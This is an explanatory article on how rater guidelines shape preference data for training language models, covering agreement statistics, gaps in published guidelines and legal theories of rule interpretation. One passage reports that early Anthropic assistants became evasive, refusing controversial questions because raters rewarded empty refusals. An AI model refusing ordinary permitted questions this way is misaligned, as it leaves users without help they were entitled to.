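# Underspecified annotation guidelines and rater discretion on borderline cases

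## What does an annotation guideline do, and how is disagreement between raters measured?

An annotation guideline is a set of written instructions for people who label data that will train an AI model. These people are called raters, annotators or labelers, and some companies call their guideline a labeling policy. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay raters to judge model output, for instance by marking which of two answers is better or whether an answer is safe. Language models now do part of this work too, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. No guideline settles every case, but raters still have to label the cases it leaves open, and those labels look the same in the training data as all the others.

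### From a prompt to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses raters' judgments to train a model toward answers that people prefer. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is used because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The developer takes a prompt (the message that a user sends to the model), generates two responses, and shows both to a rater, who marks the better one. One prompt with two responses is a preference pair.

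Suppose a user writes, "I've had a bad headache since yesterday. What should I do?" Response A recommends aspirin, water and rest. Response B only tells the user to see a doctor. A rater who is thinking of how most headaches pass will find the request harmless and response B useless. Another rater prefers B because a headache is, in rare cases, a sign of something serious, or because some users should not take aspirin.

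Few developers publish how they collect such labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the chip maker NVIDIA collected a dataset of 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair independently on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also reject both responses. The scale has no middle step, so a rater who sees no difference between the two responses must still favor one.

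The labels then train a reward model, a separate model that scores a response to a given prompt with a single number. Training adjusts it until the responses raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The main model then trains toward high scores, which is why Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective. If raters pick B in the headache pair, the reward model shifts slightly toward favoring responses that send people to a doctor. This process loses some of what the raters knew. Lambert notes that several projects reduce the graded scale to a win or loss before training, and that the winning response need not be good, since it only had to beat the alternative.

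Before raters see any response pairs, a developer who buys labels from an outside firm agrees with that firm on guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. In the NVIDIA project, raters of multilingual pairs had to penalize a response in the wrong language, and raters of programming answers had to check whether the code had enough comments.

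There is some evidence that raters absorb such instructions. The guideline for an earlier NVIDIA dataset directed raters to the substance of a response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a justification records only what a rater chose to mention, and a rater can favor the more polished answer without noticing it. Raters also get instructions beyond the written text. Wang and colleagues found that raters from one supplier gave mostly firm verdicts while raters from another hedged, and they suspect that the first supplier may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to be firm. Easier prompts in the second group could also explain the difference.

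### What the guideline leaves open

In *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture on the same method, Lambert uses a preference pair that leaves a rater little to decide. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says only that it is basically just physics. Any guideline that favors correct and informative answers settles this. If the prompt did not ask for one sentence, and both responses were correct and clear but one was two sentences long and the other three paragraphs, a guideline with no rule on length would not favor either.

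The area of discretion covers every case that the guideline does not decide, whatever its subject. The idea comes from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025), which defines discretion as the latitude raters have in applying stated principles. Raters have no latitude when all the principles favor the same response. They have latitude when two principles favor different responses (principle conflict) or when no principle favors either response (principle indifference). The headache pair comes from the paper's example of conflict, in which "Take an aspirin" does better on helpfulness and "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. The sky pair is a case of indifference. It is harmless and involves no moral or political values, but its label still matters because if raters slightly prefer longer answers across thousands of pairs, the reward model learns that longer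 is better. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that enter preference data because the people who write the criteria did not think to cover them.

A borderline case is a single case to which a rule neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. For example, a policy may prohibit "offensive language", and a response may quote an offensive phrase to teach students about it. The policy is clearly relevant, but its wording does not specify whether quoting the phrase counts as offensive language.

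A contested prompt is one on a sensitive or political matter where people's values lead them to different answers. A guideline can still fully determine the label for such a prompt. Suppose it tells raters to prefer whichever response sets out the main arguments without taking a side. If one response to "Should the state bring back the death penalty?" does this and the other argues for abolition, two raters who follow the guideline will both choose the first, even if they hold strong, opposing views on the death penalty.

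Disagreement between raters can understate or overstate how much a guideline leaves open. Raters who all like short answers will agree about the sky pair even though the guideline doesn't cover it, and a careless rater can get the death penalty pair wrong even though the guideline determines the answer.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement about safety labels to three sources, and they attach a different remedy to each. (They go on to apply the scheme to real raters of chatbot conversations.)

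Operational failure means that a rater misunderstood the task or did it carelessly. For instance, many safety datasets show the rater a user's message and the model's response but ask only about the response. A rater who marks a polite refusal as unsafe because the user's message was vile has answered the wrong question. Better training and quality control should fix such errors. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* found that raters disagreed even with verdicts that all the principles supported, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such labels as cases where the rater misread or ignored the text.

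Policy ambiguity means that competent readers can apply the same wording in different ways, as with the quoted offensive phrase. Rewriting the policy is the remedy. Value pluralism is disagreement that remains after raters understand the task and the wording, because they hold different values. For this kind of disagreement, Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation about how to accommodate the different views. More training is unlikely to help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different professional frameworks and norms.

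The headache pair can produce all three kinds of disagreement. One rater overlooks a line in response A that advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. Two others follow a rule against "risky medical advice" but differ on whether aspirin falls under it. Two more agree that the aspirin carries a small risk, but only one thinks adults should weigh small risks for themselves. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which of these happened, and a majority vote, the usual way of merging raters' labels into one, treats them all alike.

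Oesterling and colleagues point out that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is blurred. Their example is the principle that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to decide whose understanding of freedom and brotherhood will count. The rule against risky medical advice has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its author can remove the vagueness by stating whether naming a common painkiller is acceptable. The raters may well agree afterwards, but because the author has chosen between the user who wants a quick answer and the user who needed a warning. A rater who would have chosen differently still disagrees with that choice. Some ambiguity is harmless, and few people would feel overruled by a definition of "short" as under a hundred words. But clarifying a word like "harmful" or "respectful"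 is in large part settling a dispute about values by authority.

The three-source scheme also leaves out disagreement caused by items that are themselves ambiguous or lack context. The user with the headache, for example, did not mention their age or other medicines, and no rewording of the guideline will supply that information. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, includes this cause. It sorts causes into the data, the task and the rater, with ambiguous items under the data and unclear guidelines under the task. It also cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks, so part of the disagreement between two people may only reflect each person's own inconsistency. The advantage of the three-source scheme is that each source points to something a developer can do.

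### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Suppose two raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, include these counts among their test cases:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
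| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 items, so raw agreement is 0.90. Some of this would have come about without any shared understanding, just as two tossed coins match about half the time. If each rater had scattered 10 "unsafe" labels at random, both would have said "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

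kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value of 0.44 indicates much weaker agreement than the raw figure of 90% suggests, and the table shows why. At least one rater marked 15 items as unsafe, but both raters did so for only 5 of them. The 85 items that both found safe, most of them presumably easy, account for most of the raw agreement. If the borderline cases are few and lie mainly among the items that at least one rater flagged, a guideline can fail on most of them while raw agreement stays at 90%. Shankar and Bangdiwala give a more extreme example with the same raw agreement, in which each rater flags five items but never the same ones, and kappa is −0.05.

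Kappa depends heavily on how rare the rarer label is. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two veterinary examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but only one of these agreements was a "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77 with the same seven disagreements. Even within one dataset, the labels with higher percentage agreement can have the lower kappa. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, raters agreed on 98% of labels for the variety of Arabic, with a kappa of 0.419, and on 86% of labels for the safety of the response, with a kappa of 0.714.

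Statisticians have long criticized kappa for this. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, the formula treats raters as if they always guessed, so it gives no credit to two experts who correctly call nearly everything safe. Some researchers therefore also report an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of a dominant label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. Raw agreement was 92.6%, kappa 0.067 and adjusted kappa 0.853, and the paper relies on the adjusted figure to confirm that disagreements were rare. They were, but with two labels the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it can't show whether the experts spotted the same errors.

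A study of guidelines needs that information, so the objection to kappa is much weaker there. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes three LLM judges that answered "False" to nearly every item in one category. Their percentage agreement was high but their kappa was low, because they did not agree on which few items deserved a "True". It seems best to report both numbers, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, and to add the agreement for each label separately. Kowalska and colleagues compute this as twice the number of items to which both raters gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For the table above, this gives 0.94 for "safe" and 0.50 for "unsafe".

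A published kappa also depends on how the data were reviewed and filtered beforehand. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa for helpfulness ratings of 0.465 at first and 0.706 after the supplier reviewed the labels. For the later preference pairs, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 using a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Before calculating it, they removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses and kept only the three ratings per pair that agreed best. If those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3, they dropped the pair because they judged that it was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This filter removes disagreement that comes from differing values as well as disagreement that comes from operational failure. It also removes many of the pairs where a gap in the guideline would have shown up as disagreement.

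## What do actual guidelines leave to the rater?

Anyone can check a published guideline for gaps without looking at the labels. Four research projects from 2022 to 2024 published at least part of their rater instructions. These instructions leave cases open in four ways: they don't define a key word, they give two principles without ranking them, they don't cover the topic, or they explicitly let the rater decide.

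### Four sets of instructions

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because they wanted to test a training method rather than define those terms. They hoped that a wide variety of intuitions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The variety was probably limited, since roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers identified their most prolific raters.

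These raters did have a guideline, which consisted of basic instructions in a pop-up window and a linked page of worked examples for the helpfulness task. They were supposed to be very suspicious of any web link, because the model often invented addresses, and not to reward the model for claiming to have pets or a son. Raters often preferred responses with dead links anyway. Because the guideline covered that case, those labels are operational failures rather than uses of discretion. When the researchers labeled about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They called this agreement poor, although they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

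*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, includes rater guidelines that define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", give examples of each, and advise on what to do when the three conflict. OpenAI gave raters these guidelines for the final evaluation of the models. For the training labels, it had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

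A reader who mistook the printed evaluation text for the training rule would pick the wrong response in the headache pair from the previous section. Under the training rule, the response that recommends aspirin wins because it is more helpful. Under the evaluation text, the more truthful and harmless response normally wins. The more helpful one wins only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain". OpenAI's examples of such domains include medical advice, so the response that sends the user to a doctor wins.

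*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has a far more detailed guideline. The dataset, from Peking University, contains safety labels for more than 330,000 question-answer pairs. The guideline lists 14 categories of harm, many with sample rulings. For instance, a wildly wrong account of what happened on January 6th counts as safe, because the error does not concern safety, law or morality.

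*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a moderation model that flags harmful prompts and responses. For each exchange, raters judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was a refusal, and whether the response was harmful.

### Undefined words

The WildGuard instructions define harm by listing kinds of content, but many of these, such as "promoting unsafe/unethical actions" and "content detrimental to mental health", need definitions themselves. The second phrase doesn't help a rater decide whether a bleak short story about loneliness is harmful. The instructions on refusals are much more specific. They describe three kinds of response that count as refusals and six that do not, such as a response that opens with "I can't help" and then explains how to build a bomb.

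Raters agreed more on the question with the fuller instructions. Rao and colleagues report a kappa (in a version for three or more raters) of 0.72 for refusals, against 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses. In BeaverTails, raters likewise agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, which rest on the 14 categories, but on only 61% of the rankings by harmlessness, for which the guideline offers looser advice. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the wording, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. It is easier to judge whether a model refused than whether it did harm, and harder to rank two safe answers than to spot an unsafe one. Still, the figures are what one would expect if undefined words produce disagreement.

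OpenAI at first had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and substituted narrower ones, such as whether the output contains sexual content or denigrates a protected class. Another of the new questions was whether the output "gives harmful advice", which still left "harmful" undefined but applied it only to advice.

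A definition can also require raters to guess how other people would react. In a separate task on toxic language, OpenAI's raters gave the middle score to text that was slightly toxic or "could be considered toxic by some people". Raters don't know which people this means, so one who thinks of close friends and one who thinks of the general public can both apply the definition faithfully and give different scores.

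### Principles without a ranking

Ji and colleagues avoided the best-known conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness, by having raters rank responses separately on each. In the headache pair, a rater could mark the aspirin response as more helpful and the referral as safer. Someone still has to combine the two rankings to train a model, but the developer now makes that decision in one place. That seems better than leaving it to 70 raters pair by pair, if only because others can then see and criticize it.

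The harmlessness ranking left a smaller conflict to the raters. When two answers are similarly safe, raters are supposed to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, a more balanced view, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal tea cures diabetes. One answer cites the evidence and says plainly that it does not. The other describes what supporters and critics believe. The first is stronger on evidence and clarity and the second on neutrality and balance, but the guideline doesn't rank the five criteria.

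Ranking the principles only partly closes this gap. Mercor, which supplies raters to AI developers, offers its clients an undated sample, *Example RLHF guidelines*, in which raters rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". Read strictly, this ranks a slightly more helpful response first even if it is far more harmful. But the sample also has raters explain any trade-offs they made, and a strict order allows none. If the size of the differences matters, raters need to know how much harm outweighs how much help. OpenAI's conditions for the more helpful output are an attempt to specify this, but they depend on the words "much" and "slightly".

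### Silence on a topic

A missing instruction seems to have made Anthropic's early models evasive. In the harmlessness task, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and then picked the more harmful of two responses. An empty refusal is rarely the more harmful one, so it usually became the response to imitate. Raters had no way to record that a refusal was also useless. Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. The paper attributes this to raters who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

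Under the BeaverTails guideline, a flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts, legal grounds or moral guidance is safer. Raters who follow this rule will push a model away from flat refusals, even if they would have been content with a flat refusal themselves.

Guidelines that are detailed on some points can still leave others to the rater. The BeaverTails category for drugs and weapons lists concentrated sulfuric acid, hydrochloric acid and nitric acid among controlled substances, but doesn't cover whether an answer about cleaning bricks with diluted acid belongs there. The passage on helpfulness leaves the treatment of humor open. It states that humor "may not necessarily be linked to helpfulness, please consider it accordingly", so one rater may reward a joke and another may penalize it without either breaking the rule.

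The guidelines treat length similarly. OpenAI's text discourages "overly long or rambling answers". Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, an undated advice page for clients, gives a sample guideline for people who write chatbot responses: the text should be "detailed enough to provide value but concise enough to remain engaging". Both phrases address length, but neither would settle the sky pair.

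BeaverTails does have a rule for political topics. Safe answers on subjective and political matters take a neutral position and present both sides, and strong opinions count as unsafe. This rule settles many contested prompts, including the death penalty pair. The guideline makes an exception for moral issues that are "unquestionable", such as that Hitler was a bad person and that Jews were victims of the Second World War, but it gives raters no test for deciding what else qualifies. Nearly everyone would include the wrongness of slavery. The guideline lists eating dog meat as a subjective topic, which some raters will find obvious and others strange. Raters' discretion on these prompts therefore lies less in the political question itself than in choosing which of two clear rules applies.

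### Open delegation

All four projects told raters at some point to use their judgment. WildGuard's list of harms ends with "Others", a category for anything harmful "by common sense", which raters identify using their "best judgment". The authors foresaw that their list would be incomplete and assigned raters to complete it, which differs from leaving the gap unmentioned. Because of this category, a rater cannot conclude that a request is harmless just because it fits none of the named categories.

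Ji and colleagues used the same phrase for answers that are "really hard to distinguish", and OpenAI used it after its advice on trade-offs. For borderline cases, OpenAI also suggested that raters ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This is better than simply leaving the choice to the rater, because it gives every rater the same standpoint. But the answer still depends on what the rater likes in an assistant, so two raters with different tastes can both follow the instruction correctly and choose different outputs.

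Bai and colleagues left the most to rater discretion. In a Slack message, they suggested that their regular raters ask the model for important information and treat factual errors as harmful, "or just view confident inaccuracy as harmful". Raters could choose either standard, though the two give different labels to a response that is wrong but hesitant.

Raters may not notice how much the guidelines leave to them, because an instruction to use one's best judgment is easy to understand. In a survey at the end of OpenAI's project, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

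### What a rater can do with an undecided case

A rater who cannot decide a case can only mark a tie, skip the item, report it, or ask someone. The four projects differed in which of these options they offered and in what they did with the labels afterwards.

| | Options for the rater | What happened to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Choose a button near the middle of the scale; ask on Slack | The researchers left out comparisons with the weakest preference |
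| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Mark a tie; skip very unclear tasks; ask in a chat room | OpenAI dropped ties when it trained the reward model |
| Ji and colleagues | Mark the label as very uncertain; flag a wrong safety label; ask through the supplier | The research team re-evaluated comparisons that involved flagged responses |
| Rao and colleagues | Answer "unsure" | The majority label counted; the researchers removed items without at least two matching answers |

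OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the most hesitant labels out of training, but this doesn't remove rater discretion from the data. When the guideline doesn't settle a comparison, a rater who recognizes this marks a tie and the pair is dropped, while a rater with a strong personal taste marks a firm preference and the pair is kept. The remaining labels on such pairs will therefore tend to come from raters who didn't notice, or didn't mind, that the guideline gave no answer. Anthropic then weighted all remaining comparisons equally, so a firm preference with no basis in the guideline counted as much as one that followed from it.

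Bai and colleagues discussed difficult edge cases with raters on Slack as they came up. OpenAI answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and amended the instructions where they were confusing or inconsistent. For BeaverTails, the supplier AIJet collected raters' questions and discussed them with the research team almost daily for about two months. These rulings work much like legal precedents, except that a rater who joins later may never hear of them.

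Mercor advises its clients to keep a spreadsheet in which raters enter unclear cases, leads from the supplier and the client discuss them, and the answers go back to the raters. It also recommends numbering the versions of a guideline and recording which version each label was made under. Otherwise a developer may train on labels that follow an abandoned rule, or punish raters for labels that were correct when they made them. This is good advice, but it comes from a company with services to sell, and it doesn't show how many projects follow it.

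Researchers also influence undecided cases through their choice of raters. OpenAI compared candidates' labels with its own and aimed for at least 75% agreement, both on flagging sensitive content and on comparing outputs. Rao and colleagues required 80% on a screening task, and Ji and colleagues required 90% on a test. Only Bai and colleagues had no such filter, and they chose people mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model. If a screening test includes cases that the guideline leaves open, it selects people who already share the researchers' view of those cases, which makes the guideline look more decisive than it is. The effect may be modest. At OpenAI, a second, unscreened group of raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group.

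In BeaverTails, raters were still under pressure to agree with the research team after they were hired. The team checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90%. BeaverTails credits much of this rise to a clearer task, which split one broad judgment about harm into a series of yes-or-no questions. But the raters had also had two months to learn what the team would accept, and the final figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The team thought a 100% target would be unrealistic and might introduce more of their own biases.

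### Guidelines that only models read

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Instead, a model compared the responses using a written list of principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model drew a single principle for each judgment rather than consulting the whole list. Two principles can therefore never conflict within one judgment. In the headache pair, the label would depend on which principle was drawn. Over many pairs, each principle determines some of the labels, but nobody has decided which should prevail in a case like this one.

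Prompts for LLM judges can also leave decisions to the rater's discretion. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prompts a model to act as an expert rater of harmful responses, consider the response carefully and "use your overall judgement". Anthropic had given its human raters nearly the same sentence two years earlier. Human raters follow this instruction by drawing on their own experience, while a model relies on standards it acquired in training, which the prompt's writer may not know.

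In WildGuard, human raters labeled the test set and 500 further items for an audit. GPT-4 checked the labels on the synthetic part of the training data, and the researchers re-sorted items that didn't match, so the instructions to GPT-4, rather than those to the human raters, helped shape the tool. GPT-4 had to judge whether a request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", but the published prompt doesn't list any policies. Rao and colleagues tried versions with additional guidelines and found that this short one performed best overall. This shows that GPT-4's standard was close to the labels in their evaluations, but the standard is still unstated. In the audit, GPT-4 matched the majority of human raters on 95% of refusals, 92% of harmful requests and 82% of harmful responses. The human raters also agreed with each other least on harmful responses.

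People are still part of the process. The NVIDIA preference pairs from 2025 came from human raters, and *Constitutional AI* describes its method as only a partial replacement for human feedback. Even where a model does the labeling, people write the principles and may check a sample of the results. None of these papers shows how OpenAI or Anthropic divide the work between people and models in 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. Mercor recommends it to clients as an example of an excellent style guide, but that is not evidence that any particular group of raters works from it.

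### How far the published wording goes

All of this evidence comes from research papers and a supplier's samples, so it is a poor guide to commercial practice today. The intricate commercial guidelines that Lambert describes may leave far less to the rater than the texts quoted here, but they may also contain more principles that can conflict. Counting the gaps in a handful of older documents can't show which effect is larger, or what share of cases is undecided in the data behind a current chatbot.

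Even for the four projects, the published guidelines contain only part of what raters were told. Anthropic published excerpts of its longer instructions, OpenAI revised its text during the project, and none of the papers reproduces the answers researchers gave to individual questions. Someone who finds a puzzling label in Anthropic's dataset therefore cannot tell whether the rater used discretion or followed an answer given on Slack.

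## Why can a guideline not settle every case in advance?

Philosophers of language and of law have argued that no author can close every gap in a text, however long it is, so the gaps in the published guidelines may not be due only to a lack of time. Most of the philosophers' examples concern parks and animals, but a labeling guideline also consists of general words that someone has to apply to particular cases.

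### Open texture, core and penumbra

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have an "open texture". Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* translates his original German term as "porosity of concepts". Suppose someone reports a cat in the next room, and the animal then grows to a gigantic size. It could be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. As Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, past use of the word "cat" doesn't decide which.

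Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over some shades, and a sharper definition can remove that doubt. "Cat" has open texture because, even if nobody hesitates over it today, a new kind of case could raise doubt later. The WildGuard instructions, for example, spell out what counts as a refusal, but they were written with a chatbot in mind. A later model that can send emails might write "Done" and send nothing. Raters who never disagreed about refusals could well disagree about whether that is one.

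*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein and criticizes Waismann for confusing questions of meaning with questions of knowledge. The distinction matters in labeling because a log can settle whether the email went out, but if a rater knows it didn't and still can't tell whether this is a refusal, the guideline has a gap.

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, made a similar argument about legal rules. His example is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart reasoned that people could not communicate with general words unless each word had some standard instances that nobody doubts, which make up its core of settled meaning. But inventions and natural processes keep producing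 things that share some features with the standard instances and lack others. These things fall into the word's penumbra, where it neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply. Raters' borderline cases are those that fall into the penumbra of a guideline.

A judge can't decide by logic alone whether the park rule covers a toy car, because the deduction would need the premise that a toy car is a vehicle, which is the point in dispute. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, so someone has to take responsibility for classifying them. He thought such a decision could still be rational if it rested on a view of what the rule ought to be, and he warned against assuming that this must be a moral view. A rater who wonders whether three paragraphs are too long for an answer about the blue sky is also asking what the rule ought to be, and that question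 is hardly a moral one.

A rule can also fail to cover a case, which is different from being vague about it. *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following* (2005) illustrates this with an invented word, "dommal". Every dog is a dommal, nothing that isn't a mammal is a dommal, and the definition includes nothing else. Anyone who understands the definition will decline to judge whether a cat is a dommal. But people do form a view on whether a man with thinning hair is "bald", an ordinary vague word, though they may hold that view loosely and differ from one another. The sky pair is like the dommal question, because an attentive rater can notice that the guideline doesn't cover it and mark a tie. But with the quoted offensive phrase, the rater has a word to apply, will probably apply it, and may then believe that the guideline settled the case.

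### A rule for applying the rule

An author can add a rule for any unclear case, but the rule will contain general words that raters have to interpret. If raters differ on whether a quoted insult is "offensive language", the author can add that quotation for teaching doesn't count. Raters then have to decide what teaching is. A history lesson qualifies, but a comedian's podcast about where the insult came from may not. A definition of teaching might settle the podcast case, but its own general words would leave other cases unclear.

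Immanuel Kant used this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) to argue that applying rules takes a skill of judgment that rules cannot supply, since any rule for applying rules would itself need applying. Taken by itself, the regress would make it as doubtful that a car is a vehicle as that a toy car is one, yet nobody needs a second rule to see that a car is a vehicle. Wittgenstein answered in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in how they act from case to case.

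An added rule can settle real cases, and guideline writers can stop adding rules wherever raters already apply the words in the same way. But the writers can't write down everything this agreement depends on. Part of it is a shared upbringing in the language, and raters on a project as international as NVIDIA's may have little of that in common.

### When text and purpose diverge

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same year with a different example. Some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it should belong to the core, but Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule excluded the memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller had little objection to the penumbra but denied that language could fix a core without regard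 to the rule's purpose.

Anthropic's instruction to be very suspicious of web links could run into the same trouble. It was prompted by models inventing addresses, but raters might apply it to a newer model that has opened every page it links to. The instruction would still cover those links, even though none of them are invented. If Fuller is right, an author can't find every unsettled case by searching a guideline for vague words.

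Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people in fact apply rules. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs, after one had run around barking, in order to spare customers the nuisance. Each volunteer then judged four of eight incidents and rated on seven-point scales whether the thing was a dog and whether it bothered other customers. Six of the incidents were these:

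| What the customer brought | Share who saw a breach | Was a dog (mean) | Bothered customers (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog in a purse | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

The text counted for more than the purpose, since most participants thought that a harmless dog broke the rule and that an annoying robot did not. They rated the guide dog about the same as the quiet dog on both scales, but the share who saw a breach was 42 percentage points lower for the guide dog. Neither the text nor the stated purpose explains this gap. Presumably many participants considered the customer's need for the dog, which the owner had never mentioned.

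The second study used four rules and 200 volunteers, about half of them with legal training. One rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. Wearing brand-new shoes inside breaks only the text of this rule, while walking in with muddy bare feet breaks only its purpose. Across the four rules, the estimated probability that a participant saw a violation was 0.62 when only the text was broken and 0.22 when only the purpose was. The pattern also held among those with legal training.

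Struchiner and colleagues then wrote 24 cases they considered borderline. In one, a law forbids drivers to send text messages, and a driver dictates a message to his phone and causes a serious accident. One group of participants judged only whether the agent had broken the rule, while separate groups judged the text or the agent's blameworthiness. Average verdicts on the rule rose with average judgments of the text (a correlation of 0.55) and of blame (0.61). Moral disapproval therefore seems to matter about as much as wording when the wording is unclear. But in one of the 24 cases, about a 60 km/h speed limit, everyone agreed fully that the driver had broken the rule. This suggests that even careful authors can misjudge which cases are borderline, though only about ten people judged each case.

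The fourth study, with 364 participants, returned to clear cases and varied the questions on the form. Participants rated their agreement that the agent broke the rule on a seven-point scale. When the form didn't ask about blame, they rated breaches of the text alone and breaches of the purpose alone almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.54. When they also rated blame, the ratings were 4.58 and 3.45. The researchers suggest that people who can express disapproval separately take the rule question to be about something else, and so read the rule more literally. Raters might respond the same way if a developer puts a harm rating next to a rule-compliance question. Other changes to the form may matter less. *Judging facts, judging norms*, which examines how people label data about rule violations, reports no significant difference between asking about violation and asking about compliance.

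Hannikainen et al. (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found the same general preference for a rule's letter over its spirit in a larger project, which had 5,794 participants in all and included a survey experiment across 15 countries. The preference varied in strength by country and was stronger among legal experts than laypeople. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes a scenario in which a law punishes any driver whose breath test shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash violates only the law's text, while one who has taken ecstasy violates only its purpose.

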